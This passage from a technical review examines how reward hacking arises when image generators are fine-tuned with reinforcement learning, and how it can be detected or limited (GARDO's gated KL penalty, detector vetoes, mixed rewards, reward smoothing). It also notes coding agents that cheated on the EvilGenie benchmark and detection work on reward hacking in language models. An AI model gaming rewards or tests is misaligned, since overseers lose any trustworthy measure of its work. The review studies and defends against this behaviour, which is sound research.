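Evidence from language models is more favourable to resets. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that resets improved a model trained to summarise text and led it to outputs on which the reward model was more accurate. They attribute this to resets steering training away from sharp peaks, where a tiny change in the output causes a large change in the reward. If true quality varies smoothly, the reward model must be wrong somewhere near such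 a peak. They acknowledge that this explanation doesn't cover flat regions where the reward model is wrong. Images with blurred backgrounds probably fall in such a region for a text-recognition reward, because the blur barely changes the reward as long as the letters stay legible.

*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) keeps the original model as the reference throughout and speeds up training by adjusting the penalty's strength according to the reward. A developer could also combine the two ideas by penalising only flagged images, as GARDO does, but always pulling them towards the original model. The slowdown would return, but only for about a tenth of the images. The GARDO paper doesn't report how quality compares with and without the reset.

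### Does the KL penalty prevent hacking or delay it?

Liang and colleagues hold that the penalty mainly delays hacking. Liu and colleagues conclude the opposite, that it is "not empirically equivalent to early stopping". In their text-recognition runs, accuracy was almost the same with the penalty (0.92) as without it (0.93), but the ImageReward score was 0.95 with the penalty and 0.58 without it. The untuned model scored 0.87 on ImageReward.

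He and colleagues' runs with DiffusionNFT, in which GenEval was the proxy and the ordinary penalty applied to every image, support a bit of both:

| Run | Steps | GenEval | Aesthetic | ImageReward | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0 | 0.63 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 400 | 0.94 | 4.23 | 0.62 | 5.66 |
| Penalty, $\beta$ = 0.04 | 400 | 0.72 | 4.87 | 1.14 | 11.51 |
| Penalty, $\beta$ = 0.04 | 1,200 | 0.90 | 4.55 | 0.89 | 10.04 |

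Between steps 400 and 1,200 of the penalised run, the proxy rose and all three quality scores fell, as they would if the penalty only delayed hacking. But at a GenEval score of 0.90, the penalised model's HPSv3 score was still far above the other run's 5.66 at 0.94. A delay alone wouldn't produce that gap unless quality collapses very suddenly between 0.90 and 0.94.

The formula suggests why both sides might be right. Every picture with a perfectly lettered sign gets a text reward of 1, whether its background is sharp or blurred. Among these pictures, a generator trained with the penalty should keep the untuned model's proportions of sharp and blurred backgrounds. Without the penalty, nothing keeps those proportions from changing, and early stopping doesn't restore them. So for a rule-based reward with a maximum, the penalty can preserve quality at the same reward.

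The penalty protects much less against a flaw that comes with a higher proxy reward. For example, a blurred sign with perfect lettering gets a proxy reward of 1.0, while a sharp sign with one wrong letter out of five gets 0.8. If the untuned model produces both equally often, then with a $\beta$ of 0.04 the blurred sign would end up $e^{5}$, or about 150, times as likely as the sharp one. Training usually stops long before that, so here the penalty only slows the shift toward blurred signs. The same should be true with a preference model that gives higher scores to oversaturated pictures.

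This explanation is untested, and it doesn't fully account for Liang and colleagues' observations, which include rule-based rewards. They compared the kinds of faults in the pictures, whereas Liu and colleagues measured average quality. A penalised run could have the same kinds of faults in fewer pictures.

### Cancelling the reward

Ban and colleagues remove the incentive instead. Their reward has three parts. A preference reward measures general appeal, a faithfulness reward gives the share of requested details that are present, and a constraint reward penalises unrequested additions where the prompt calls for strict adherence. They standardise each part across the batch, so 0 is average, and then add them with equal weights. The detectors for garbled text and photorealism act only on the preference part:

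$$v_i = \max_{h}\; g_i^{(h)}\, r_i^{(h)}, \qquad \bar{z}_i = z_i - v_i \max(z_i, 0)$$

Here $z_i$ is the standardised preference reward of image $i$. The detector output $r_i^{(h)}$ is 1 if detector $h$ finds its target flaw, and $g_i^{(h)}$ is 1 if that flaw would conflict with the prompt. If both are 1 for any detector, then $v_i = 1$, which triggers the veto.

Suppose three images with garbled text have preference rewards of 1.5, 0.3 and −0.8. After the veto, their rewards are 0, 0 and −0.8. An image without garbled text keeps its preference reward, so a dull picture gets no bonus for lacking garbled text.

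If the detectors' results were added to the reward, a dull image that passed could score higher than an appealing one that failed. Suppose half the batch passed a detector. Standardising the results would give +1 to the images that passed and −1 to the rest. A dull image with a preference reward of −0.8 would then rise to 0.2 by passing, while an appealing one with 0.8 would fall to −0.2 by failing. The generator could therefore earn reward by avoiding anything that might look like lettering.

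The veto cancels the preference reward but doesn't punish the flaw. In the first table, image 1 still has an advantage of 0.21 after the veto, because its reward falls to the old average and the group's new average is lower. In a weak group, a vetoed image can therefore still become more likely. (The table shows GRPO advantages with text recognition as the only reward. Ban and colleagues train with DiffusionNFT and also divide by the batch's standard deviation, which changes the size of the advantages but not their signs.)

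Ban and colleagues' claim that the one-sided veto avoids creating a new target to exploit is only partly true. If the detector misses the garbled text in a high-scoring image, that image keeps its reward while a similar image with detected text loses it, so training still favours flaws that the detector misses.

They tested the design on FLUX.2-dev with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. The figures are win rates over the untuned model on 1,000 prompts from Arena users:

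| Version | Own preference reward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| No detectors | 0.642 | 0.581 |
| Detectors as a veto | 0.635 | 0.571 |
| Veto without the applicability check | 0.559 | 0.570 |
| Detectors as an added reward | 0.526 | 0.419 |
| Average of the no-detector and veto models | 0.660 | 0.626 |

The veto clearly beats the added reward. When Ban and colleagues' own preference reward is the judge, the 95 percent intervals for the win rate are 0.609 to 0.660 for the veto and 0.499 to 0.553 for the added reward. The order is the same with GPT-5.4 as the judge, and on 791 prompts from MMRB2, where the win rates are 0.563 and 0.467. However, the intervals reflect only the choice of prompts. Ban and colleagues trained each version with a single random seed and reported the best of five checkpoints, so a second run could give somewhat different numbers.

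Adding the veto didn't raise the overall win rate, since the model without detectors did about as well, at 0.642. Clean lettering accounted for 9 percent of the veto model's wins and 3 percent of the other model's, which suggests that the detector for garbled text worked. But the veto model also had more clear losses to the untuned model, 234 compared with 204. Only 92 prompts were losses for both, so the two models mostly failed on different prompts.

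That led Ban and colleagues to average the two models. Each run trains a small set of adjustments to the frozen original network, and the combined model uses half of each set:

$$\Delta W = \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta W_{\text{no detectors}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta W_{\text{veto}}$$

Averaging two checkpoints from the veto run reached only 0.644, so they credit the difference between the reward recipes for the gain to 0.660. But checkpoints from one run are naturally more alike than models from separate runs. A fairer comparison would average two separate runs of the same recipe, which they don't report. On the Arena leaderboard, where people vote, the averaged model scored 1,202, with a margin of error of 13 points, and the model without detectors scored 1,190, so the votes don't show whether averaging helped. Both scored far above the untuned model's 1,133.

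### Training on the auxiliary scorers as well

If the auxiliary scorers can recognise a bad picture, the simplest idea is to make them part of the reward. He and colleagues tried this without a KL penalty:

$$R = 0.8\,R_{\text{text}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{Aesthetic}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{ImageReward}}$$

With the mixed reward, the generator learned the text task much more slowly than with GARDO. The first table shows how this can happen. Image 4 has four wrong characters, but its high auxiliary scores give it an advantage of 0.37, so training makes the generator more likely to produce it.

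The weights also understate the influence of the auxiliary scorers. If the formula uses raw scores, each scorer's influence depends on how much its weighted score varies within the group. For the five signs, the standard deviations after weighting are 0.11 for text, 0.04 for Aesthetic and 0.05 for ImageReward. The two auxiliary scorers together therefore have nearly as much influence as the text reward, despite a combined weight of 0.2. Standardising each score first, as Ban and colleagues do, would make each scorer's influence proportional to its weight.

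He et al. published only the text-reward curve for this comparison, which shows that the mixture was slower but not whether its images were better or worse than GARDO's.

Other experiments show that mixing rewards can improve the pictures. When Liang and colleagues added HPS to the GenEval reward, the generator kept the requested objects and produced richer, more natural scenes. Reward hacking still took over with enough training, so they recommend early stopping.

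Their measurements also show slower progress when rewards are combined. In 300 iterations on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, their method reached a GenEval score of 0.976 when GenEval was the only reward and 0.924 when they trained on CLIP, HPS and GenEval together. With GRPO, the corresponding scores were 0.962 and 0.771. Conflict between the rewards may not be the only cause, because each reward's prompts made up only a third of the batch in the combined runs.

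Ban and colleagues' results are the best evidence for mixing rewards. With their own preference model as the only reward, the tuned FLUX.2-dev won 50.7% of its comparisons with the untuned model. With only the faithfulness reward, it won 36.6%. Using both raised the win rate to 58.9%, and adding the constraint reward raised it to 64.2%. The added rewards measured qualities that people want and that the preference model largely missed. Aesthetic is a weaker candidate because it favours realistic pictures, and a developer who maximises it trains that bias into the generator on every prompt.

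Hong and colleagues found that combining HPS with the object detector made improvements steadier, but the pictures still looked oversaturated and distorted. They then added ArtifactReward, their vision-language question about visible artifacts, to five different reward settings. T2I-R1, one of the five, already combines several rewards, including HPS. GPT-4o judged the results for the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro as follows:

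| Training reward | Realism without ArtifactReward | Realism with it | Aesthetic score without it | Aesthetic score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Object detector | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Prompt-matching model | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| HPS and object detector | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

ArtifactReward raised realism in every setting. With HPS, realism had been below the untuned model's 0.55, and it rose well above that. The aesthetic score fell most in the three settings that include HPS. Hong and colleagues attribute this to less exaggerated colour, which is probably right, since the score hardly changed with the object detector. Whether this is a loss depends on how much one trusts GPT-4o's aesthetic scores, which favour strong colours.

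A scorer that becomes part of the reward can no longer serve as an independent check, because training will exploit its mistakes too. A developer who adds ImageReward to the reward should remove it from $U$ and replace it with a scorer that training doesn't maximise.

### When the flag is wrong

Suppose image 1 is a good picture of the plain, weathered sign the prompt asked for, but both auxiliary scorers ranked it last because it looks dull. With the gated KL penalty, it keeps its advantage of 1.06, and the generator learns from it a little more slowly. A veto cuts its advantage to 0.21, so the generator learns much less from it. With the mixed reward, training makes the image less likely.

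Mistakes on random images mostly waste time. Consistent mistakes are more harmful because the generator learns from them. That is probably why Ban and colleagues' applicability check mattered so much with their own preference reward. The check stops the photorealism detector from vetoing photographs that users asked for.

A veto works poorly with GARDO's percentile gate. The gate flags two or three images in every group, and a high $U$ requires a high rank on the proxy, so the flagged images are usually among those the generator would learn most from. Early in a run, most flags may be false alarms. In the earlier example with 2 percent of images hacked, a veto would cancel the rewards of roughly ten good images for every hacked one. With the KL penalty, the same false alarms only slow some of the learning.

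The reward can also be reduced gradually as disagreement between estimators grows, as in Singha's (2026) *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, though that method was tested only in grid worlds and on simulated robots. SURE's reliability weights do something similar for image generators. In language models, *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) found that cutting suspect rewards helped even with an imperfect detector. Among high-scoring responses, genuine ones kept 78 to 82 percent of their reward, while exploits kept 5 to 7 percent. When the cuts were more severe than at the best setting, they began to suppress genuine behaviour.

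If a hacked image isn't flagged, it gets its full reward under both the gate and the veto, and the gate applies no KL penalty to it. A mixed reward doesn't need a flag, so it can still lower the image's reward if the auxiliary scorers rank the image low. But with a mixed reward, the scorers' biases affect every image in every group.

For flags from $U$ alone, the gated penalty is the safest choice. A veto becomes reasonable once people have checked a sample of its detections and found most of them correct. Ban and colleagues designed their two detectors only after auditing failures, and they did not train a version of Ideogram 4 with a detector because they saw no clear exploits left to veto. The responses can also be combined, as in the FLUX.2-dev runs, which kept a very weak KL penalty (weight 0.0001) alongside the veto.

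## Budgeting the extra computation

The computation needed to score the training pictures depends mainly on whether the detector rates them one at a time or in pairs. For a group of $G$ pictures, rating each one separately takes $G$ runs, while comparing every pair takes $G(G-1)/2$. The table gives the counts for groups of 24. The last column multiplies them by 48, the number of prompts Ban and colleagues use in each training step.

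| Detector | Evaluations per prompt | Evaluations per step |
|---|---|---|
| One scorer, one picture at a time | 24 | 1,152 |
| Aesthetic and ImageReward | 48 | 2,304 |
| Every pair, in one order | 276 | 13,248 |
| Every pair, in both orders | 552 | 26,496 |
| Each picture against one base-model picture, in both orders | 48 | 2,304 |
| Checklist of 18.2 questions (Ban and colleagues' average) | up to 437 | up to about 21,000 |

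Turning scores into win rates also involves 276 comparisons per scorer for 24 pictures, but these compare two numbers and take almost no time. In a pairwise method such as Pref-GRPO, each comparison requires running a large model on two pictures. The Pref-GRPO experiments use groups of eight, which require 28 comparisons per prompt. Merge sort could fully rank 24 pictures in at most 89 comparisons if the judge were always consistent, but real judges sometimes contradict themselves, and a few early mistakes could misplace many pictures.

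Among the detectors based on the proxy's own confidence, SURE gets its variance from the same run as the score, while TextNorm has to compute an extra score for each alternative prompt.

### Small scorers

He and colleagues call the cost of Aesthetic and ImageReward negligible. A gradient step takes them about 49 seconds on eight A800 GPUs, including both sampling and training, but they publish no separate timing for the scorers. At that rate, a run of 600 steps would take about 65 GPU-hours. (For comparison, one stage of text-recognition training in *ReCAST* (2026) takes about 37.)

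Judging by the model sizes, "negligible" seems about right. Aesthetic and ImageReward together have roughly 0.75 billion parameters, and each runs once per picture. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has about 2.5 billion and runs at least ten times per picture. If computation is proportional to parameters times runs, the two scorers add about 3 percent to sampling, and a smaller share to the whole training step because the generator's training passes take more computation than its sampling. This is only an estimate, but a developer can measure the real figure in a few minutes by timing the scorers on a thousand stored pictures.

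One published measurement seems to contradict this. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, train a generator that also judges its own pictures, with groups of 12 on L20 GPUs:

| What scores the pictures | Seconds per step |
|---|---|
| The generator itself | 2.51 |
| HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward on every picture | 7.43 |
| A 7-billion-parameter vision-language judge on every picture | 10.38 |

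Three small scorers nearly triple the time per step. Most generators, including this one, work on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, which a separate network must decode into pixels before an ordinary scorer can use it. The generator here scores its own latents, so the 2.51 seconds include no decoding. The other two rows include it, and Chen and Pan attribute most of the extra time to it. In GARDO, the proxy already needs decoded pictures, so the auxiliary scorers can use the same pixels without further decoding.

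Decoding takes up a larger share of generation time when training uses fewer denoising steps than ordinary use. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that decoding and text processing together take about 7 percent of the time to generate a picture. The first denoising step takes 0.33 percent and each later one about six times as long, which implies about 46 steps. With only ten steps, as in GARDO's training, the same decoding and text processing would take about 27 percent. A detector that decoded the pictures a second time would therefore waste far more time than the two small scorers take. SURE avoids decoding altogether by scoring latents directly.

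### Vision-language judges

In Chen and Pan's measurements, the judge took 2.95 seconds longer per step than the three small scorers, or about a quarter of a second more per picture. That judge answers only one question about each picture. A checklist involves several questions per picture, and a larger judge takes longer to answer each one.

Ban and colleagues do both. Their judge has 27 billion parameters, and each step produces 1,152 pictures. With an average of 18.2 faithfulness questions per picture, that comes to about 21,000 answers per step, or roughly 3 million over 150 steps. The real number is lower because the questions form a tree. If the judge finds no dog in the picture, the software marks "Is the dog brown?" as failed without sending it to the judge. The judge also answers all the questions at one level of the tree in a single call, so a tree with two levels, for example,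 would need about 2,300 calls per step. The constraint checklist adds at most about 3,000 more answers.

These questions supply the reward, so a developer who only wants a flag doesn't need them all. The garbled-text detector needs one question per picture. The photorealism detector needs a reference picture from the untuned model and two judgements, one for each order of the two pictures. If all the pictures for a prompt share one reference, the references add 48 pictures to the 1,152, or about 4 percent. Judging both orders takes up to 2,304 judgements per step, but fewer in practice because the applicability check excludes some prompts.

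Before training began, Ban and colleagues had Gemini models write the checklists and decide which detectors apply. This one-time step takes about three calls per prompt, or about 30,000 for their 10,000 prompts, regardless of how many images the run later generates.

Memory can be a harder limit than time. At two bytes per parameter, the usual precision, Aesthetic and ImageReward take about 1.5 gigabytes, a 7-billion-parameter scorer takes 14, and a 27-billion-parameter judge takes 54. FLUX.2-dev takes 64, so it can't share an 80-gigabyte GPU with that judge. The developer has to put the judge on other GPUs or split the models across several. With separate GPUs, the judge can score one group while the generator makes the next, so the step takes little longer if the judge keeps up, but the developer still pays for the hardware. Training never changes the auxiliary scorers, so they need no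 memory for gradients or optimizer state.

### Video

He and colleagues leave open whether their method scales to video, because it depends on auxiliary scorers and video generation is already resource-intensive. A five-second clip might have 81 frames, so scoring every frame of 24 clips takes 1,944 runs per scorer for one prompt. But generating clips also takes much more computation than generating images, so a small scorer's share of the total may hardly change.

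A bigger problem is that image scorers can't judge motion. In one example from *CoRe* (2026), the prompt describes a moving subject, but the untuned model renders it still. Every frame of that clip could get a high aesthetic score. To detect the missing motion, a scorer has to process many frames together, which usually requires a much larger model.

*Diffusion-DRF* (2026) shows how little memory may be left for an auxiliary reward model. The method trains a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters and uses a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model as the reward. On sixteen 80-gigabyte A100s, peak memory was 75 gigabytes per GPU. A second 7-billion-parameter model needs 14 gigabytes for its weights alone, so it wouldn't fit alongside the first at peak use.

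The same experiments compare the time per step of three training methods:

| Method | Seconds per step |
|---|---|
| VideoAlign | 22.50 |
| Diffusion-DRF | 23.73 |
| Flow-GRPO | 75.00 |

Flow-GRPO is the slowest because it generates a group of videos for every prompt. The other two methods send the reward's gradient back through the last few denoising steps, so they can learn from a single video. But computing $U$ requires ranking each video within a group, which these methods don't generate. A developer could instead compute win rates against stored videos from the untuned model, but would have to generate and score those first.

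Memory also limits the group-based methods themselves. According to *SHIFT* (2026), storing every stage of denoising takes too much memory for video, and the risk of reward hacking is especially high where no program can verify the result. Video therefore needs checks at least as much as images do but leaves less memory for them. *CoRe* instead updates the reward model along with the generator, and a full run takes about 8 GPU-hours on H100s. Supervising the reward at two denoising stages instead of one made training take 2.3 times as long without significantly improving resistance to reward hacking.

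### Smoothing the reward instead

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* objects that methods like GARDO often need extra modules or training losses, which make the system more complex. Its alternative, RSA-FT, uses only the proxy. It tries to steer training away from sharp peaks in the reward, as resetting the reference model may also do, by replacing the score of a picture $x$ with the lowest score of any picture very close to it:

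$$R_{\text{flat}}(x) = \min_{\|\delta\| < \rho} \tilde{R}(x+\delta) \approx \tilde{R}\left(x - \rho\,\frac{\nabla \tilde{R}(x)}{\|\nabla \tilde{R}(x)\|}\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is a small change to the pixels, $\rho$ limits its size, and the gradient $\nabla \tilde{R}(x)$ points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. The approximation takes one step in the opposite direction, which lowers the score by about $\rho$ times the length of the gradient. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.01, picture A scores 0.80 with a gradient of length 20, and picture B scores 0.75 with a gradient of length 2. The smoothed scores are about 0.60 and 0.73, so B now ranks higher. RSA-FT applies the same idea to the generator's weights. It finds the small change in the weights that lowers the reward most and computes the training update from the changed weights.

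The evidence is encouraging but mostly comes from other reward models. In a run that trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2, reward sharpness correlated negatively with PickScore (−0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). With AlignProp, one of the training methods tested, the average PickScore fell from 20.55 to 20.21 without smoothing and rose to 21.53 with it. The gains were much smaller on the newer Stable Diffusion 3. The human study had only 17 participants.

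RSA-FT avoids auxiliary models but still needs extra computation. Changing the pixels requires a gradient through the reward model, and changing the weights requires another through the generator, so the gradient work per step probably about doubles. A small scorer needs only one forward pass per image. The complexity objection is more convincing for GARDO's many settings, such as the flagged share, the reset rule and the diversity weighting, although RSA-FT also adds two settings.

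The gradient-based method also works with fewer types of reward, since edit distance and object counts have no useful gradient. The paper leaves GRPO-style training to future work. Averaging the score over several noisy copies of a picture would avoid the gradient, but with eight copies the proxy would run eight times as often. Smoothing also can't correct a score that is wrong over a wide, flat region, such as the text reward's score for a blurred storefront with perfect lettering.

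### Scoring fewer pictures

The simplest way to reduce the extra computation is to score a random quarter of the groups. This cuts the scoring by three quarters and still gives a reasonable estimate of how a run is going, but at most about a quarter of the hacked images can be flagged. Skipping whole groups is better than scoring six images from each, because win rates are coarse in small groups.

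Since $U$ can never exceed the win rate on the proxy, only pictures with a high proxy reward can be flagged. With 24 pictures and a threshold of 0.5, those are the top 11 on the proxy. Scoring only these would save computation, but their auxiliary win rates depend on the scores of the other 13. Without those scores, the top 11 can only be ranked against each other, and when all 11 are hacked, none of them stands out. Comparing the top 11 with stored scores from the untuned model's pictures solves this, but requires generating and scoring those pictures once.

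A developer can also use lightweight scorers to choose which pictures to send to a judge that needs more computation. If $U$ selects three pictures from each group of 24, Ban and colleagues' judge would process 144 pictures per step instead of 1,152, and the maximum number of faithfulness answers would fall from about 21,000 to 2,600. The judge can then correct false alarms, but it cannot catch a hacked picture that the lightweight scorers rank well, because it never receives that picture. This is likely to happen with warped objects, given Aesthetic's poor record on them.

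Chen and Pan measured the benefits and drawbacks of sending only some pictures to external scorers. Their three external scorers supply part of the reward instead of flagging unreliable rewards, so the results apply only loosely here. The method compares the scores from the generator's own judge with those from a copy of the judge frozen early in training. When the two sets of scores differ by an unusually large amount, the method sends the three pictures with the most inflated scores to the external scorers. This happens in about a quarter of the steps, so one picture in 16 gets an external score, and a step takes 2.91 seconds instead of 7.43.

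At this rate, choosing the most inflated pictures gave a GenEval score 1.3 percentage points higher than choosing at random. The benefit of the whole selection method over a fixed schedule grew as external scores became scarcer:

| Share of pictures scored externally | GenEval, fixed schedule | GenEval, selected pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 0.585 | 0.602 |
| 1/32 | 0.556 | 0.575 |
| 1/64 | 0.501 | 0.535 |

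The untuned model scored 0.495, so the fixed schedule at 1/64 lost almost all the benefit of training. Going from 1/16 to 1/32 saved only about 0.2 seconds per step, which is hardly worth the lower score.

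## Testing whether the flags are right

Evaluating a detector requires testing separately whether training goes better with it and whether the images it flags are the hacked ones. A penalty on randomly chosen images might slow reward hacking too, so a detector with useless flags could still improve a run. Accurate flags also don't guarantee a better model. The veto that Ban and colleagues tested made lettering cleaner without raising the overall win rate.

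The published evidence for GARDO is almost entirely about training.

### GARDO's benchmark results

He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the text-recognition reward and, in separate runs, on the GenEval reward. They measured each proxy on that task's own test prompts. They measured quality on DrawBench, which has 200 prompts in 11 categories, with four images per prompt. They measured diversity as the average distance between images made for the same prompt, again using DINOv3.

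After 2,000 steps on GenEval, the results were:

| Training | GenEval | PickScore | CLIP text match | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0.63 | 22.40 | 28.2 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 28.4 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| Penalty on every image, $\beta$ = 0.01 | 0.81 | 22.50 | 28.7 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without its diversity term | 0.95 | 22.10 | 28.6 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
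| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 29.4 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO reached the same proxy score as training without a penalty, and HPSv3 fell by 0.43 instead of 2.97. Penalizing every image gave the best HPSv3 score in the table, but its GenEval score was 14 points lower after the same number of steps. The argument for GARDO over penalizing every image on this task is therefore that it raises GenEval faster. The GARDO paper doesn't report how the two methods would compare if training with the penalty on every image continued until GenEval also reached 0.95.

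The text-recognition runs look similar:

| Training | Steps | Text accuracy | PickScore | CLIP text match | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0 | 0.58 | 22.40 | 28.2 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 600 | 0.93 | 21.82 | 27.9 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| Penalty on every image, $\beta$ = 0.01 | 600 | 0.86 | 22.45 | 28.6 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| GARDO without its diversity term | 600 | 0.91 | 22.41 | 28.7 | 9.22 | 19.89 |
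| GARDO | 600 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 28.7 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| GARDO | 1,400 | 0.96 | 22.31 | 28.7 | 9.51 | 21.03 |

After 400 steps of training with DiffusionNFT, GARDO scored 0.95 on GenEval, the proxy, and 12.17 on HPSv3, which measures quality. Both scores were higher than with a uniform penalty or no penalty. Its diversity score of 14.57 was the highest of the tuned models but still a third below the untuned model's.

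Two smaller experiments had similar results. On FLUX.1-dev, with HPSv2 as the proxy, GARDO learned faster than training with a uniform penalty and did better on the other scorers. In a counting experiment, the training prompts specified one to nine objects and the test prompts ten or eleven. For prompts specifying ten objects, the model trained with GARDO generated the right number 38 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the model trained without a penalty and 1 percent for the untuned model.

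These are good results, but the phrase "without reward hacking" in the paper's title is too strong. If HPSv3 stands in for true quality, the results include some reward hacking as He and colleagues define it, because the full method ended slightly below the untuned model on GenEval (9.27 against 9.70) and fell below it on text recognition between steps 600 and 1,400. The tables also have no error bars, so the gap between 9.70 and 9.75 could easily be noise, though the gap between 6.73 and 8.61 is unlikely to be.

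### Which scores count as independent

He and colleagues list five scorers as "unseen". Two of them, Aesthetic and ImageReward, are GARDO's own auxiliary scorers. Better scores on these two are partly a result of how the method chooses images to penalise, so they are weak evidence that the images improved. (The tables above leave them out for this reason.)

That leaves PickScore, HPSv3 and the CLIP text match. The CLIP score is little help on GenEval, because it rose even in the run without a penalty. Most of the evidence comes from PickScore and HPSv3, which both give GARDO's images higher scores than those from unpenalised training in both tasks. This is reassuring, but neither score can replace human judgement of the images. He and colleagues show example images but report no human ratings.

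### The missing controls

GARDO's gate, reference resets and diversity weighting could each have improved the results. The diversity weighting doesn't use the flags, yet it accounts for about a quarter of the HPSv3 gain over unpenalised training on GenEval (0.66 of 2.54 points) and about a third on text recognition (0.53 of 1.64). The flags should therefore be judged by the version without diversity weighting.

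That version still combines the gate with the resets, and no published run separates them. The resets alone might explain the speed, though it is harder to see how they would protect quality. A weak penalty on any tenth of the images might protect it, but neither the December 2025 paper nor the GARDO project page, as of May 2026, includes a run that penalises a random tenth.

A smaller confounder is that the runs with a uniform penalty follow the paper's recommendation not to divide advantages by the standard deviation, but GARDO's pseudocode refers to the formula that includes this division. The difference probably matters little, because removing the division without any penalty raised the HPSv3 score on GenEval only from 6.73 to 6.91.

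A developer who wants to know what the flags contribute could run these controls, without the diversity term:

| Control | Images that get the penalty | Reference model | What a comparison with GARDO tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flags | As many per group as GARDO flags, chosen at random | Resets | Whether it matters which images are penalised |
| Proxy only | The same number, with the highest proxy rewards | Resets | Whether the auxiliary scorers add anything |
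| Weak uniform penalty | All, with the same total penalty | Resets | Whether concentrating the penalty helps |
| No resets | Flagged images | Fixed | What the resets contribute |

GARDO mostly flags images with high proxy rewards, which are the ones the generator learns most from. Random flags fall on all kinds of images, including those that training is already making less likely. GARDO could therefore beat random flags just because it restrains the generator where it is learning fastest. The proxy-only control flags images by proxy reward alone, so if GARDO beats that too, the auxiliary scorers are providing useful information.

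Running GARDO and each control three times would take 15 runs. A 600-step run takes about 65 GPU-hours, so the total would be roughly 1,000 GPU-hours, which most groups that train image generators could manage.

### Labelling flagged and unflagged images

Even with all these controls, the developer would only know that the flags help training, not how often they are right. He et al. show a few flagged images and note their high proxy rewards and very low scores on the other scorers. But the method selects images that rank high on the proxy and low on two of those scorers, so it would find such images whether or not people thought them bad.

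To find out how often the flags are right, people have to label images, including images that the detector did not flag. Two numbers summarise the outcome. Precision is the share of flagged images that are hacked, and recall is the share of hacked images that the detector flags:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

$TP$ (true positives) is the number of hacked images the detector flags, $FP$ (false positives) is the number of clean images it flags, and $FN$ (false negatives) is the number of hacked images it doesn't flag. A developer who labels only flagged images can calculate precision but can't tell how many hacked images the detector misses.

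A sound test could go like this:

1. During training, save all the images from several steps spread over the whole run, with their proxy rewards, auxiliary scores and values of $U$.
2. Draw a random sample of flagged images and another of unflagged ones from each of those steps.
3. Ask several people to compare each image with the untuned model's, in random order and without knowing which images have flags or what scores they got.
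4. Estimate precision and recall for each step separately, since both change as hacking spreads.

A developer who saves $U$ as well as the flag can later calculate what precision and recall any other threshold would have given.

The unflagged sample should include images with low proxy rewards, because a hack that the generator fails at now may succeed a hundred training steps later. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that gives coding agents opportunities to cheat on programming problems, some agents cheated and still failed the tests that were visible to them. A search limited to successful solutions would have missed these cases.

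The raters also need to agree with each other. If they wrongly mark 5 percent of clean images as hacked, these mistakes can nearly equal the number of hacked images the detector missed, because clean images usually far outnumber hacked ones.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. A developer saves 100 groups of 24 images, 2,400 in all, and the detector has flagged three in each group, or 300. People label 150 of the flagged images and find that 60 are hacked, or 40 percent. They also label 350 of the 2,100 unflagged images and find 21 hacked, or 6 percent. Scaling both samples up to the full set gives:

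| Hypothetical counts | Hacked | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 126 | 1,974 | 2,100 |
| Total | 246 | 2,154 | 2,400 |

Precision is 120/300, or 40 percent, and recall is 120/246, or 49 percent.

Without the scaling, the estimate of recall would be far too high. In the labelled samples, 60 of the 81 hacked images (74 percent) had a flag, but flagged images are overrepresented there because the developer labelled half of them and only a sixth of the others.

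The detector's precision of 40 percent is about four times what random flags would achieve, since only 246 of the 2,400 images, or about 10 percent, are hacked. The detector also catches about half of the hacked images, while the same number of random flags would catch one in eight. This comparison with chance needs no extra labels or training, so there is little reason to leave it out.

Overall accuracy would be misleading. The detector classifies 2,094 of the 2,400 images correctly, or 87 percent, but a program that never flagged anything would get 90 percent.

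With samples of this size, the 95 percent interval for precision runs from about 32 to 48 percent. Recall is less certain because it depends on the 21 hacked images in the unflagged sample. If between 4 and 9 percent of all unflagged images are hacked, recall could be from about 39 to 59 percent. The real uncertainty is larger because images made for the same prompt tend to be hacked together. A developer who can pay for a few hundred more labels should use most of them on unflagged images from new prompts.

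Rater mistakes can distort the results more than a small sample does. If raters marked 5 percent of the clean images as hacked, measured recall would fall from 49 to about 36 percent with the same detector.

It is also worth testing the threshold on data that was not used to choose it. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking in language model transcripts, does this strictly by training the detector on all but one source of transcripts and testing it on the remaining source. For images, the developer could choose the threshold on a text-recognition run and test it on a GenEval run. This would make it easy to recognise a threshold that works only for the proxy it was tuned on.

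### A scorer kept out of everything

People can label hundreds of images but not every image from every run, so developers still need an automatic measure of quality between rounds of labelling. A held-out scorer provides one, as HPSv3 does in most of GARDO's experiments.

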